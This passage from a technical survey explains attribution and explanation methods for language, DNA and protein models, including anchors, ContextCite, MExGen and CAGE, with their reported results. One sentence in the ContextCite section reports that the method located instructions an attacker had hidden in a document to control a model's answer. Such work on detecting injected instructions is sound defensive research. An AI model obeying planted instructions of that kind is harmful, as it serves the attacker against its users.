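A precision of 0.97 allows exceptions, and the user doesn't know what they are. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues, 2021) looks for sets of words that fix the prediction without exception within a defined range of changes to the other words. For each word outside the set, the method finds the *k* words with the closest embeddings and takes the smallest box that contains those embeddings. The prediction must stay the same wherever the left-out words move within their boxes. Of the sets that meet this condition, the method chooses one that minimizes the number of words or some other measure.

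Sampling can't prove that the prediction never changes within a box, because a box contains infinitely many points. La Malfa and colleagues use verification programs, which either prove this or return a counterexample. One of their two search methods uses the counterexamples to choose which words to test. If changing only "dull" and "slow" reverses the prediction, any valid explanation must contain at least one of them. The program finds the smallest set that includes a word from every counterexample so far and sends it to the verifier. If the verifier proves that this set fixes the prediction, the search ends. Otherwise, the program adds the new counterexample to the list and repeats the search.

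They used this test to check anchors for small fully connected and convolutional networks. The texts were film reviews from the SST dataset and Twitter posts. A language model had proposed the replacement words used to find the anchors.

| Network | Texts | Average precision of anchors | Anchors that passed the robustness test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Film reviews | 0.996 | 12.5% |
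| Fully connected | Twitter | 0.975 | 7.5% |
| Convolutional | Film reviews | 0.995 | 0% |
| Convolutional | Twitter | 0.971 | 5.4% |

Nearly all the anchors failed, which shows that a precision close to 1 isn't evidence that a rule has no exceptions. It doesn't show that swapping in a similar word would usually change the prediction. An anchor fails if there is a single exception in the box, and most points in a box don't correspond to any word, so the exception may be an input that no text could produce. La Malfa and colleagues also note that anchors were never meant to guarantee that there are no exceptions.

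The same program can repair an anchor by adding the fewest words that make it robust. It can also search for an explanation that leaves out certain words, such as people's names. If none exists, changing those words within their boxes can reverse the prediction, which La Malfa and colleagues count as bias. They found this for a review that names the actress Salma Hayek and the director Julie Taymor. However, a large enough box will make almost any word matter, and the boxes in that test covered each word's 375 nearest neighbors, compared with 15 or 25 in the test of anchors.

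Larger ranges also make explanations longer. When La Malfa and colleagues let every embedding move by a distance of up to 0.1 in any direction, the smallest explanation for "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings" was the whole phrase. They tested the method on 40 texts of up to 100 words, with networks far smaller than a modern language model.

### Words that are enough by themselves

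The search for anchors keeps about half the other words in each sample, so it never tests the anchor alone. *What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) sets a stricter condition with the *sufficient input subset*, a minimal set of words that keeps the model's output above a chosen threshold when a mask replaces everything else.

Their method first masks the word whose loss lowers the output least, then repeats this with the remaining words until none are left. It then restores the words in reverse order until the output reaches the threshold. The restored words form the first set. To find another, the method masks that set permanently and starts again, stopping when the rest of the text no longer brings the output to the threshold. Because earlier sets stay masked, a text can have several sets with no words in common.

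The toy classifier gives "not good" a 0.9 probability of being a negative review. The method masks "good" first, because "not" alone still gives 0.6. It keeps only "not", the same as the anchor, if the threshold is 0.55, and keeps both words if the threshold is 0.8.

Each round runs the model once for each remaining word, so one pass over a 100-word text takes 100 + 99 + … + 1 = 5,050 model runs. The result may not be the smallest possible set, because Carter and colleagues guarantee only that no single word can be dropped from it.

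If the model reaches the threshold even when every word is masked, the method returns no words, since no particular words are responsible for the prediction. This is an advantage over anchors, because an anchor search could return an arbitrary word here.

Carter and colleagues applied the method to networks that predict how reviewers rated a beer's aroma. One review had three separate sets of words, each enough for a positive prediction. Grouping the sets from many reviews showed what the networks had learned. Some of a convolutional network's sets contained fruits, such as "grapefruit", "mango" and "pineapple". Others contained general praise like "delicious" or "very nice", which suggests that the network didn't always separate a beer's aroma from its other qualities. A recurrent network relied more on combinations like "complex aroma". Sets from one network were usually not enough for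 the other to make the same prediction, although the two performed about equally well.

The sentences people had marked as describing the aroma often weren't enough either. This may be because the network used other evidence, or because a few words surrounded by masks are very unlike a normal review. Likewise, words that are enough to produce the same output when the rest of the review is masked aren't necessarily the reason for the model's output on the full review.

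### Words the prediction can't do without

Being enough for a prediction is different from being necessary for it. If a model predicts "positive" only when "very" and "good" are both present, both words together are enough, but removing either one changes the prediction. If a model predicts "negative" whenever it finds "dull" or "slow", either word is enough, and only removing both changes the prediction.

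*Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) introduces FRED, a method that looks for necessary words. FRED alters each word with a probability of one half and averages the model's outputs over the samples. It then finds the smallest set of words whose absence lowers the output by at least 15% of that average. The same samples provide a score for each word and show which small edits changed the classification. When the prediction requires every word in a list to be present, FRED picks the one that occurs least often, because removing it takes the fewest deletions.

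FRED scores sets of up to ten words using about 3,000 samples. On average, one sample in 1,024 lacks all the words in a given ten-word set, so 3,000 samples give a 95% chance that at least one does. But a set's score is the average over the samples that lack it, which is only about three samples for a ten-word set, so scores for large sets are very noisy.

One version of FRED replaces each sentiment word with a word of the opposite sentiment, such as "great" with "awful". This makes the effect larger but also adds new evidence against the prediction. The other version uses a mask.

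Lopardo and colleagues compared the masked version with other methods on restaurant reviews classified by RoBERTa. Each method selected about 13% of the words.

| Method | Drop in confidence when only the selected words remain | Drop when the selected words are removed |
|---|---|---|
| FRED | 0.517 | **0.548** |
| Anchors | **0.509** | 0.538 |
| LIME | 0.527 | 0.528 |
| SHAP | 0.766 | 0.323 |

Lower numbers in the first column mean the selected words are closer to sufficient, and higher numbers in the second mean they are closer to necessary. FRED is practically tied with Anchors and LIME in this table, although Lopardo and colleagues describe it as significantly more faithful than the other methods. On IMDb reviews with the same model, keeping only FRED's words lowered confidence by 0.201, compared with 0.463 for Anchors, but FRED also selected more of the words (6.9% versus 3.7%).

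The first column also shows how much anchors depend on the rest of the text. The search accepts them because the prediction stays the same when about half the other words are removed, but removing all the other words cut the model's confidence by about half on average.

### Rules about retrieved documents

Anchors can also explain one property of a longer output. Ribeiro and colleagues used one to explain why an English-to-Portuguese translation system translated "This" as "Esta" in a particular sentence. The anchor was the words "This", "is" and "question", which makes sense because "Esta" is feminine, as is the Portuguese word for "question".

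*Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to language models that search for documents and answer with them in the prompt. Each unit is a whole document, or *source*. The user writes a test that the answer either passes or fails, for example whether it contains a certain phrase or contradicts medical evidence. The test can be ordinary code or another language model.

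A *retention rule* names sources whose presence always makes the answer pass, and an *omission rule* names sources whose absence always does. Unlike anchors, these rules must hold for every possible combination of sources. In an invented example, a clinic's chatbot retrieves five documents about Long COVID and wrongly plays down a treatment. The rule is that the answer contradicts the clinical evidence whenever documents 2 and 4 are both present. Neither document is enough by itself, so a curator would know to check them together.

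Checking that rule takes eight model runs, one for every combination of the other three documents. To find all such rules, the program starts with the full set of sources and works down to smaller sets. Suppose there are four sources and the answer fails the test with sources 1, 2 and 3. Any rule about only some of those three would also apply to this combination, so the program can reject all seven smaller subsets without running the model on them.

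With ten sources, there are 1,024 combinations. On HotpotQA questions, the program needed about 500 runs to find all retention rules, 250 for omission rules and 750 for both. Beyond ten sources, the number of runs can become impractical. Rorseth and colleagues suggest grouping the sources, discarding the groups that don't appear in any rule, and splitting the rest. In an illustration with 50 sources, this takes at most 78 runs. But a rule about two of 50 sources covers 2⁴⁸ combinations, so 78 runs can't guarantee that it has no exceptions.

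Rorseth and colleagues then tested whether the rules matched expectations. They gave GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 questions with five sources each, two of which were supposed to be necessary for the answer. The program found nearly all the expected retention rules, but also many unexpected ones, in which the model answered correctly without both necessary sources. Almost all the omission rules it found were expected, but it missed many of the expected ones.

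Mislabeled sources explain some of the unexpected rules. In other cases the models guessed from memory, despite an instruction in the prompt to answer "N/A" if the sources weren't enough. These rules still accurately describe what the models did, but they are wrong as a guide to which documents contain the answer.

The test setup makes answers from memory especially confusing. When there were no sources, the program recorded "N/A" without running the model. If a model already knows an answer and gives it whatever the sources contain, every combination of sources passes except the empty one, so the program reports a separate rule for each source, including irrelevant ones. Each rule is true, but a user could easily conclude that every document supports the answer. Anchors for confident predictions have the same problem. Running the model without any sources would show that it didn't need them.

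Random variation in the answers also makes it harder to find rules without exceptions. A rule about two of ten sources has to pass in all 256 combinations of the other eight. If each answer independently has a 99% chance of passing, the chance that all 256 pass is only about 8%, so the program would usually miss the rule. In the experiment with five sources, taking a majority vote over up to ten answers hardly changed the results, but rules there had to pass in far fewer combinations.

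*RUBEN* (Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues, 2026) turns the method into an interactive tool. It can show only the minimal rules, and users can edit a source or switch models and search again, for example to test a system's safety instructions. According to the paper, random variation in the model, or in a second model that judges the answers, may change the rules from run to run. The 2025 paper suggests that future work could address this by accepting rules that hold with some minimum confidence, as anchors do.

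## Explaining text that a model generates

*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" into French as "Le chien est noir". To score an English word such as "black", a removal method would drop it, run the model again and measure the change in the output. But the output is a sentence, so the method first needs a way to turn sentences into numbers.

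The model also generates one token at a time, using the tokens it has generated so far as part of its input. When it generates "noir", its input already includes "Le chien est", so these output words also help to produce the next one.

### Turning an answer into a number

If the model's token probabilities are available, a common target score is the average log-probability of the original answer:

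S(x) = (1/ℓ) × Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, possibly with some units removed, and y is the original answer, which has ℓ tokens. The model reads x followed by y, without generating new text, and the program records the probability of each token of y.

Suppose each French word is one token, and removing "black" lowers the probability of "noir" from 0.8 to 0.02 without changing the probabilities of the other three words. (The numbers are invented.) The average then falls by ln(0.8/0.02)/4, or 0.92. In a 100-word answer, the drop would be only 0.04, and small shifts in the other 99 words could hide it. Using the sum instead of the average wouldn't help, because that multiplies every unit's score by the same factor. Scoring only the part of the answer that matters works better.

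Earlier words in the old answer also help the model predict later ones. If the answer contains "Houston, Texas", the model reads "Houston" before the program scores "Texas", so "Texas" stays likely even if the prompt no longer mentions either place.

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* also scores the old answer, but it treats a prompt token as unknown instead of deleting it. To score the token, it divides the answer's probability given the full prompt by the answer's probability when that token is unknown, then takes the logarithm. The second probability is a weighted average over the whole vocabulary, as in input marginalization. The method uses Bayes' rule to calculate the weights from the explained model's own probabilities, so it doesn't need a second model such as BERT. Tokens that are easy to guess still get low scores.

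Many commercial models return only text. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tests several ways to compute a numerical score by comparing the original answer with the one the model gives when the input is changed.

| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Sentence similarity | The embeddings of the two whole answers |
| BERTScore | The embeddings of individual tokens, matched between the answers |
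| BARTScore | How likely a second model is to write the original answer after reading the new one |
| Entailment | How strongly each answer implies the other, according to a model trained to judge this |

In their example, a model answers the question of where Beyoncé was born, with a short biography as context. It originally answers that she was born and raised in Houston. Without the words "and raised" in the biography, it answers that she was born in Houston, and the similarity falls from 1.0 to 0.4. Both answers give the same birthplace, so part of this drop reflects wording.

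The choice of measure has a large effect on the explanation. With DistilBART, a small summarization model, explanations based on sentence similarity and on BERTScore ranked the input units in nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.91). Explanations based on log-probability correlated with those from the text-only measures at only 0.43 to 0.58. Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend log-probability where it is available, because the units it ranked highest also had large effects according to the other measures. BERTScore was the best substitute when log-probability was unavailable.

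### Scoring the old answer or writing a new one

Log-probability measures how likely the model would have been to write exactly the same words, while the similarity measures show how far the model's new answer is from the old one. The original words can become less likely even when the new answer is similar to the old one, or remain likely when the new answer is different.

*Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* gives two wordings of the same medical advice, "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy". If an edit to the prompt made the model switch from one to the other, the old wording's log-probability could drop sharply while the advice stayed the same. The answer can also change when the log-probability barely does. For example, if a model always picks the likelier of "yes" and "no", an edit that lowers "yes" from 51% to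 49% changes its answer to "no".

A model's answers also vary by chance, so comparing one answer with another can be misleading. The method in *Visualizing token importance* samples many answers to the original prompt, then replaces a token with one of its nearest neighbors in embedding space and samples again. It compares how similar the original answers are to each other with how similar they are to the new ones. Suppose the original answers have an average similarity of 0.90 to each other. The token hardly matters if their average similarity to the new answers is 0.89, but it does matter if that average is 0.70.

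In one example, a request for legal advice, the output depended on the person's name, which should have been irrelevant. But replacing a word with a close neighbor tests only small changes. Changing "black" to "dark" might barely alter the French sentence, even though the translation depends on the dog's color.

### Why this word and not another

A score for "noir" mixes several reasons together. "Est" makes an adjective likely, "black" makes it a color word for black, and "chien" makes it masculine. A *contrastive* target separates them by comparing the word with an alternative that the user chooses:

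target score = log p(noir) − log p(blanc)

"Est" makes both "noir" and "blanc" more likely, which cancels much of its effect and leaves "black" with a comparatively high score. If the alternative is "noire", the feminine form, "chien" should have the high score instead. Yin and Neubig (2022) found in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* that contrastive scores differ from scores for the chosen word alone and are easier to interpret.

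Contrasting two words also has a mathematical advantage. A model computes a raw score for each word and converts these into probabilities by dividing by a common total. That total cancels out in the contrast, so the difference in log-probabilities equals the difference in raw scores. Without an alternative word, explaining the log-probability can give quite a different result from explaining the raw score.

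### MExGen: from sentences to phrases

Long documents make explanations expensive, because every altered version requires another model run. MExGen, the method from Monteiro Paes and colleagues, saves runs by examining only a few sentences closely:

1. It divides the text into sentences and scores them.
2. It selects a few of the highest-scoring sentences and splits them into phrases or words.
3. It scores the text again with these smaller units, leaving the other sentences whole.

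MExGen finds phrases using a grammatical tree of the sentence. It treats a branch of up to ten words as a phrase and splits longer branches further. A second pass rejoins fragments such as "to" and "the store". Users can exclude units that don't interest them, such as punctuation or instructions in the prompt.

An article with 40 sentences of 20 words has 800 words, so leave-one-out needs 800 altered versions to score every word. MExGen needs 40 altered versions to score the sentences. If it then splits three of them into five phrases each, the second round scores the other 37 sentences and the 15 phrases, which takes 52 more versions, for a total of 92.

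MExGen can score units with leave-one-out, C-LIME or L-SHAP, and the compute each needs grows in proportion to the number of units. C-LIME fits a linear surrogate to about five or ten altered texts per unit and removes at most two or three units at once. L-SHAP averages a unit's effect over small sets of its nearest neighbors, much like the sliding window in *llmSHAP*.

Small removals keep the altered text close to the original, but they can understate the importance of repeated information. If a news article states its main point in four sentences, removing any three of them leaves the point in the text, so all four may score close to zero.

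Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested the scores by removing up to 20% of the tokens, highest-ranked first, and measuring how much the output changed. The table shows four of their eight combinations of model and dataset. Higher numbers are better, but they are comparable only within the same row.

| Model and task | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBART, XSUM news summaries | 13.6 | 13.8 | 13.1 | 9.4 |
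| Llama-3-8B, XSUM news summaries | 22.4 | 22.2 | 22.1 | 20.2 |
| Flan-UL2, CNN/Daily Mail summaries | 32.1 | 32.0 | 32.1 | 33.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, SQuAD questions | 56.4 | 57.0 | 54.9 | 38.5 |

All three versions of MExGen beat PartitionSHAP in seven of the eight combinations. Leave-one-out did nearly as well as the more complex methods, so most of the advantage must come from something the three versions share, such as their units or their small removals. The small removals seem to matter, because C-LIME clearly beat Captum's version of LIME with DistilBART on XSUM. Captum's version had the same units and at least as many model runs, but it could remove many units at once.

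However, the test removes only a fifth of the text, which suits methods that make only small removals. In the exception in the third row, PartitionSHAP did better when more of the text was removed. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest a similar reason for this, which is that PartitionSHAP itself removes larger parts of the text.

They also asked two models to rank the parts of an article by their importance to the summary. IBM's Granite-3.3-8B did badly. On XSUM, its ranking scored 9.5 when judged by log-probability, compared with about 19 for MExGen. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, scored 13.5 on CNN/Daily Mail, the same as leave-one-out and just below C-LIME's 14.1. A strong model's own ranking can therefore come close to those of attribution methods, at least when the test uses only the order of the parts and not numerical scores.

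In a user study, 88 machine-learning practitioners at a technology company compared highlighted articles. When asked which highlights better explained how the model had produced its summary, 57% chose those based on BERTScore and 35% chose those based on log-probability. Participants rated C-LIME significantly above L-SHAP, although the two had scored almost the same in the automated test. They didn't rate C-LIME significantly above PartitionSHAP (p = 0.57), although the gap between those two in the automated test was large for the same model (13.6 to 9.4). Participants saw only the article, the summary and the colors, so their answers measure plausibility.

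### ContextCite: a few sentences out of many

Often a user wants to check one claim in a long answer. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, score the sentences of a source document by their effect on a *statement*, which can be any continuous stretch of the answer:

1. Each sentence of the document has a one-half chance of removal.
2. The model reads what is left, the question and the answer up to the statement. The program records the probability p of the original statement.
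3. It converts p to log(p/(1 − p)), because a straight line fits this scale better than one that stops at 0 and 1.
4. It repeats this, typically 32 to 256 times, and fits a linear surrogate with a penalty on the total size of the coefficients. This kind of regression, called LASSO, sets most coefficients to exactly zero.

In one example, ContextCite explained an answer about the weather in Antarctica using only 32 altered versions of a 98-sentence document. Ordinary regression can't estimate 98 scores from 32 measurements. The penalty makes this possible if only a few sentences matter, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that this was often true for summaries and answers to questions. Two sentences accounted for most of the Antarctica answer, and the effect of removing both was close to the sum of the effects of removing each alone.

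A linear surrogate assumes that the effects of sentences add up, which won't always be true. If an answer needs two sentences together, the surrogate has to divide their joint effect between them. Every subset of sentences is equally likely to be sampled, so with no penalty and unlimited samples, the fit would give Banzhaf values. Repeated facts are also hard to detect with few runs. If four sentences state the same fact, all four are removed in only one of 16 altered versions on average, or two of 32.

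In tests with two small models on three datasets, ContextCite, using 32 altered versions of the context, matched or outperformed leave-one-out, gradients, attention weights and text similarity. Attention weights performed almost as well with Llama-3-8B but poorly with Phi-3-mini.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish sources that *cause* a statement from sources that *support* it. Ordinary citations are meant to support. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, no sentence supports the claim, but ContextCite should find the one that the model misread. If the model answered from memory, no sentence should get a high score. (The search for rules about retrieved documents, by contrast, could list every document in that case.)

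The difference also gives a way to check claims. Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave a model only the sentences that had most influenced its answer and asked whether the answer followed from them. This predicted whether the answer was correct much better than asking the same question with the whole document. ContextCite also helped find instructions that an attacker had hidden in a document to control the model's answer. It ranked them as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

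### Five choices that fix the question

ContextCite gives scores only to the source document. Other methods also give scores to words the model has already written. Nguyen argues that such methods often answer different questions, so their scores have no clear meaning until the user specifies five things, which together form an *attribution contract*:

- the score, such as a probability or a log-probability;
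- what stays fixed;
- the part of the output to explain;
- the process by which the model generates text;
- the units that can receive a score.

In the translation example, Integrated Gradients gives most of the credit for "noir" to "Le chien est" if every earlier token can receive a score. These words do help predict the next word. If the French words stay in the input but can't receive a score, most of the credit goes to "black". Both results are correct, but only the second shows which English word "noir" translates.

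The *self-attribution fallacy* is Nguyen's term for reading the first kind of result as if it were the second. Suppose a summary contains an invented fact, and the scores for that fact fall mostly on the summary's preceding words. A sentence in the source document may still have caused the error, but a developer might conclude that the document played no part and try to change how the model generates text. To find such a sentence, the developer has to hold the summary's earlier words fixed and score only the document.

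To see how common the problem is, Nguyen ran Integrated Gradients on OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model, with 120 short questions. The model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the total absolute attribution, and the question received 25%. Another 10% went to general instructions, and 36% to formatting tokens, especially the marker at the start of the text. The answers had at most 16 tokens, so the share for the model's own tokens could be quite different in longer answers.

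Nguyen then changed one choice at a time and compared the rankings of the prompt tokens.

| Change | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top five tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own tokens can or can't receive scores | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Raw score or log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Raw score or probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability or probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

The last row is surprising because a higher probability always means a higher log-probability. The gradient of the probability is the gradient of the log-probability multiplied by the probability, so a single gradient would rank the tokens identically for both targets. But Integrated Gradients averages gradients over many points, and the probability differs between them. A point where the answer is very unlikely, as it often is near the baseline, contributes almost nothing to the probability scores but may contribute a lot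 to the log-probability scores.

Some of the disagreement could also be numerical error, because Integrated Gradients works poorly on this model. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, so its output can jump whenever the model switches to different sub-networks (experts) along the path, and gradients don't capture jumps. If an output were 0 for the first half of the path and 1 for the second half, the gradient would be zero almost everywhere, and the scores would miss the whole change.

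Completeness therefore fails, meaning that the scores don't sum to the actual change in output. Nguyen measured the gap on 60 of the questions, as a percentage of the actual change. The median gap was 56% with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200, so adding steps didn't reliably help. When Nguyen fixed the choice of experts to the one for the real text, the gap fell from 37% with 50 steps to 17% with 200. Two other mixture-of-experts models behaved similarly in pilot tests.

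In Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model, the choices that cause jumps stay fixed along the path. The model's gap generally shrank with more steps, reaching 13% after 2,048 steps in one version. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't prove that the way they generate text causes the difference.

Scores that don't satisfy completeness can still be useful. On OLMoE, for 91% of the targets, removing the top-ranked tokens changed the target score more than removing tokens in random order. The size of the completeness gap was a poor predictor of whether a ranking would pass this test.

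All these results come from one attribution method, and nearly all from one small model and 120 short questions, but the general point doesn't depend on the exact figures. Nguyen's framework doesn't include a rule for choosing a contract, because the choice depends on what the user wants to know.

### Following influence through the answer

Holding the model's earlier words fixed means that attribution scores measure only the prompt's direct effect. When a model reasons step by step, much of the prompt's influence may pass through intermediate sentences. Suppose a word problem gives some prices, and the model writes their total before using it to reach the final answer. The prices would get low scores even though the answer depends on them.

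CAGE, the method from *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, follows chains of influence between sentences. For each generated sentence, it scores every earlier sentence, which it can do with any existing attribution method. It sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. It then multiplies the scores along each path and adds up the products.

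Suppose a prompt has two sentences, A and B, and the model writes two more, which are an intermediate step and a conclusion. (The scores are invented.)

| | Score of A | Score of B | Score of the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate step | 0.9 | 0.1 | – |
| Conclusion, direct | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Conclusion, with the step traced back | 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = **0.64** | 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = **0.36** | – |

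B looks three times as important as A if only direct effects count, but A is more important once its effect through the intermediate step is included. The formula Y = W(I − W)⁻¹ gives these combined effects for all tokens or sentences at once, where W is the table of rescaled scores and I is the identity matrix.

In tests with Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of up to 8 billion parameters, CAGE improved on five methods that count only direct effects. Average gains reached 40%, and the largest single gain was 134%. The tests used tasks that require several steps, where CAGE can help most, and it makes no difference when the answer is a single sentence.

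The rescaling gives zero to a sentence that counted against the conclusion, so the scores can't show that the model reached the conclusion despite that sentence. It also makes the prompt's scores add up to 1, even if the model would have given the same answer from memory without the prompt. Multiplying along paths can also assign credit wrongly. If the intermediate step contains one fact from A and one from B, and the conclusion uses only the fact from B, CAGE still gives A credit for the conclusion.

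### Which reasoning steps matter?

A user may want to explain the model's reasoning itself. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, studied 20 solutions to hard math problems, averaging 144 sentences each, by a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. Removing a sentence from the middle would leave later sentences referring to something that isn't there, so Bogdan and colleagues instead let the model continue from different points and checked which final answers it reached.

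One earlier approach interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to give a final answer. A sentence is important if the answers change once the model has written it. By this measure, sentences that carry out calculations matter most. But the model's plan may have already determined which calculation it would do. If the forced answers become correct only after the calculation, this method assigns no importance to the plan.

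Bogdan and colleagues therefore let the model finish its reasoning. They generate 100 continuations from just before a sentence and 100 from just after it, then compare the final answers. One of their problems asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasons that five digits at four bits each give 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. As an invented example, suppose 30 of the 100 continuations reach 19 when they start before a sentence that proposes checking the result, and 90 of the 100 do when they start after it. That sentence would be very important even though it does no calculation.

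If the continuations from before the sentence tend to begin by expressing the same idea in other words, the two sets of answers will look alike and the sentence will seem unimportant. Bogdan and colleagues therefore exclude continuations that begin with a similar sentence. If the model almost always writes that sentence, few of the 100 continuations may remain.

By this measure, sentences that make plans or express doubt about earlier steps mattered more than calculations. Because the model itself wrote every continuation, the method avoids the strange inputs that affect most removal methods. But explaining a 144-sentence solution requires 14,400 continuations, or about 30 million tokens if each is half as long as the average solution.

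Two methods that use the network's internals partly support the resampling results. In one, Bogdan and colleagues identified attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences. These heads also attended more to sentences that express planning or doubt, but their attention correlated only weakly with the effects measured by resampling (0.22). In the other, they blocked all attention to a sentence and measured the change in each later sentence. The correlation with resampling was 0.20 overall and 0.34 for sentences close together. Bogdan and colleagues consider this substantial because resampling is noisy and includes indirect effects, but it is still too low for one method to replace another.

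They also chose problems that the model solves between 25% and 75% of the time, so that it could give either a right or a wrong answer. On easier problems, the model may still reach the right answer after almost any change of plan.

### Conversations with many turns

AI agents add messages from users and results from software tools to the text that the model reads. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) gives the example of an airline's support agent that told a customer in turn 28 that travel insurance would pay a full refund. An ordinary attribution method pointed to turn 27, which only confirmed the cancellation, but the claim came from turn 24, where the agent had decided that the customer was eligible. The agent based that decision on the customer's health reason in turn 23 and an insurance record in turn 9, which it had found using the ID the customer gave in turn 3.

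Tokengeist finds such chains by repeating the attribution. It scores all earlier turns for the claim and picks the top three. If one of them is an agent message, it scores the turns before that message in the same way, and so on for up to eight steps. It stops at user messages. If it reaches a tool's result, it goes to the message in which the agent called the tool. Finally, it drops links that score less than 85% of the strongest link from the same turn.

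Tang and colleagues tested this on customer-agent conversations from two existing benchmarks. The table shows results for the longer conversations, from TauBench. "Links" is an F1 score, which penalizes both missing and wrong links between turns. "Sources" is the percentage of original sources that the method found.

| Scoring method | Links, one step | Links, traced | Sources, one step | Sources, traced |
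|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B's attention | 20.3 | 52.5 | 18.6 | 89.1 |
| Text similarity | 10.3 | 14.7 | 39.8 | 76.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B's attention, its own conversations | 32.1 | 58.7 | 31.3 | 89.3 |

A one-step method can't find a chain, so some improvement was inevitable. Tracing also returns more turns, which tends to raise the percentage of sources found. A high percentage is therefore weak evidence, since text similarity (second row) uses nothing from inside a model and still found 76.5% of the sources after tracing. But its score for links stayed low, so the quality of the scoring method matters for finding the right path.

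GPT-4.1 generated the TauBench conversations, but the traces in the first row come from a smaller model that read the transcripts. They may therefore show where a piece of information came from without showing why GPT-4.1 used it. In ContextCite's distinction between support and cause, they are closer to support. The third row avoids this problem because Llama wrote the agent's messages itself, but it covers only the conversations in which Llama's version stayed close to the original.

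The benchmark's correct answers also came from language models. Three models each produced a set of links, and a majority vote decided the final version. People reviewed an earlier model's links for 100 claims and resolved the 1.1% of cases where the models disagreed most. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that matching these links isn't the same as matching the causes inside the model.

Even so, a record of where a claim came from could save a reviewer a lot of time, as in the refund case. But the longest chain behind a TauBench claim has about seven links on average. If each link were independently right 90% of the time, all seven would be right only 48% of the time.

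## DNA, protein and time-series models

Many of these methods also work on sequences that aren't language, and some of the choices become easier. DNA is already divided into units, the letters A, C, G and T. The obvious way to remove a letter is to replace it with one of the other three, because the result is always another DNA sequence.

A single letter means very little on its own, though. Cells switch genes on and off partly with proteins called *transcription factors*, which bind to short recurring patterns in DNA called *motifs*. A typical model reads a stretch of DNA and predicts a laboratory measurement, such as how strongly a certain protein binds there. Its users usually want to know which motifs the prediction depends on, so they still have to identify motifs from the letter scores.

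### Changing every letter

*In-silico mutagenesis* (ISM) tries every other letter at every position, one at a time, and records how the prediction changes. According to *Improving deep models of protein-coding potential with a Fourier-transform architecture*, a sequence of L letters takes 3L model runs. A 1,000-letter sequence takes 3,000, plus one for the original. Proteins have 19 alternative amino acids at each position, so a chain of 300 takes 5,700.

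*Predicting gene expression using millions of yeast promoters reveals cis-regulatory logic* averages the three changes at each position and reverses the sign to get one score. If the three substitutions lower the predicted gene activity by 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 (invented numbers), the original letter scores +0.5. The resulting motifs largely matched those from Grad-CAM, a gradient method from image recognition.

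Nair, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2020) call running time the main drawback of ISM. Their program, *fastISM*, speeds up ISM for convolutional networks. The early layers of these networks combine only nearby positions, so changing one letter leaves most of their results unchanged. fastISM recomputes only those that the change can affect.

Like leave-one-out, ISM can miss redundant evidence, such as two copies of a motif when the model needs only one.

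### DeepLIFT

Networks usually take DNA in *one-hot* form. Each position has four numbers, with a 1 for the letter that is present and a 0 for the other three. One backward pass gives a slope for each of the four, and gradient × input keeps only the slope of the letter that is present. Like ISM, gradient × input can miss redundant evidence.

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, illustrate the problem with a small network that adds two inputs and caps the output at 1. Suppose each input represents one copy of a motif, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. When both copies are present, the sum is 2 but the output is 1.

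| Method | Score of one copy | Score of the other |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one copy at a time | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient × input | 0 | 0 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.5 | 0.5 |

DeepLIFT, the method from that paper, compares the input with a baseline that the paper calls a reference, here a sequence with neither copy. From the reference to the input, the sum rises by 2 and the output by 1, so DeepLIFT uses the ratio ½ where a gradient method would use the slope of zero. It propagates such ratios through the network in a single backward pass, and the scores satisfy completeness.

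The ratios can also mislead. If a model's output equals the smaller of two inputs, the basic rule gives all the credit to that input, although both matter. A later version of DeepLIFT handles positive and negative contributions separately to reduce this problem.

For DNA, Shrikumar and colleagues got sensible results with two references. One contains the average frequency of each letter, and the other is a set of random shuffles of the original sequence, with the scores averaged over the set. Shuffling keeps the letters but breaks up most motifs. Shuffled DNA is probably the closest any of these sequences has to a neutral value, since a shuffled sentence would be very strange input for a language model.

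### Slopes that point away from real DNA

The four numbers at a position always add up to 1 in real data, so training doesn't determine how a network behaves on inputs with any other sum. *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics* (Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo, 2023) shows that this adds noise to gradients.

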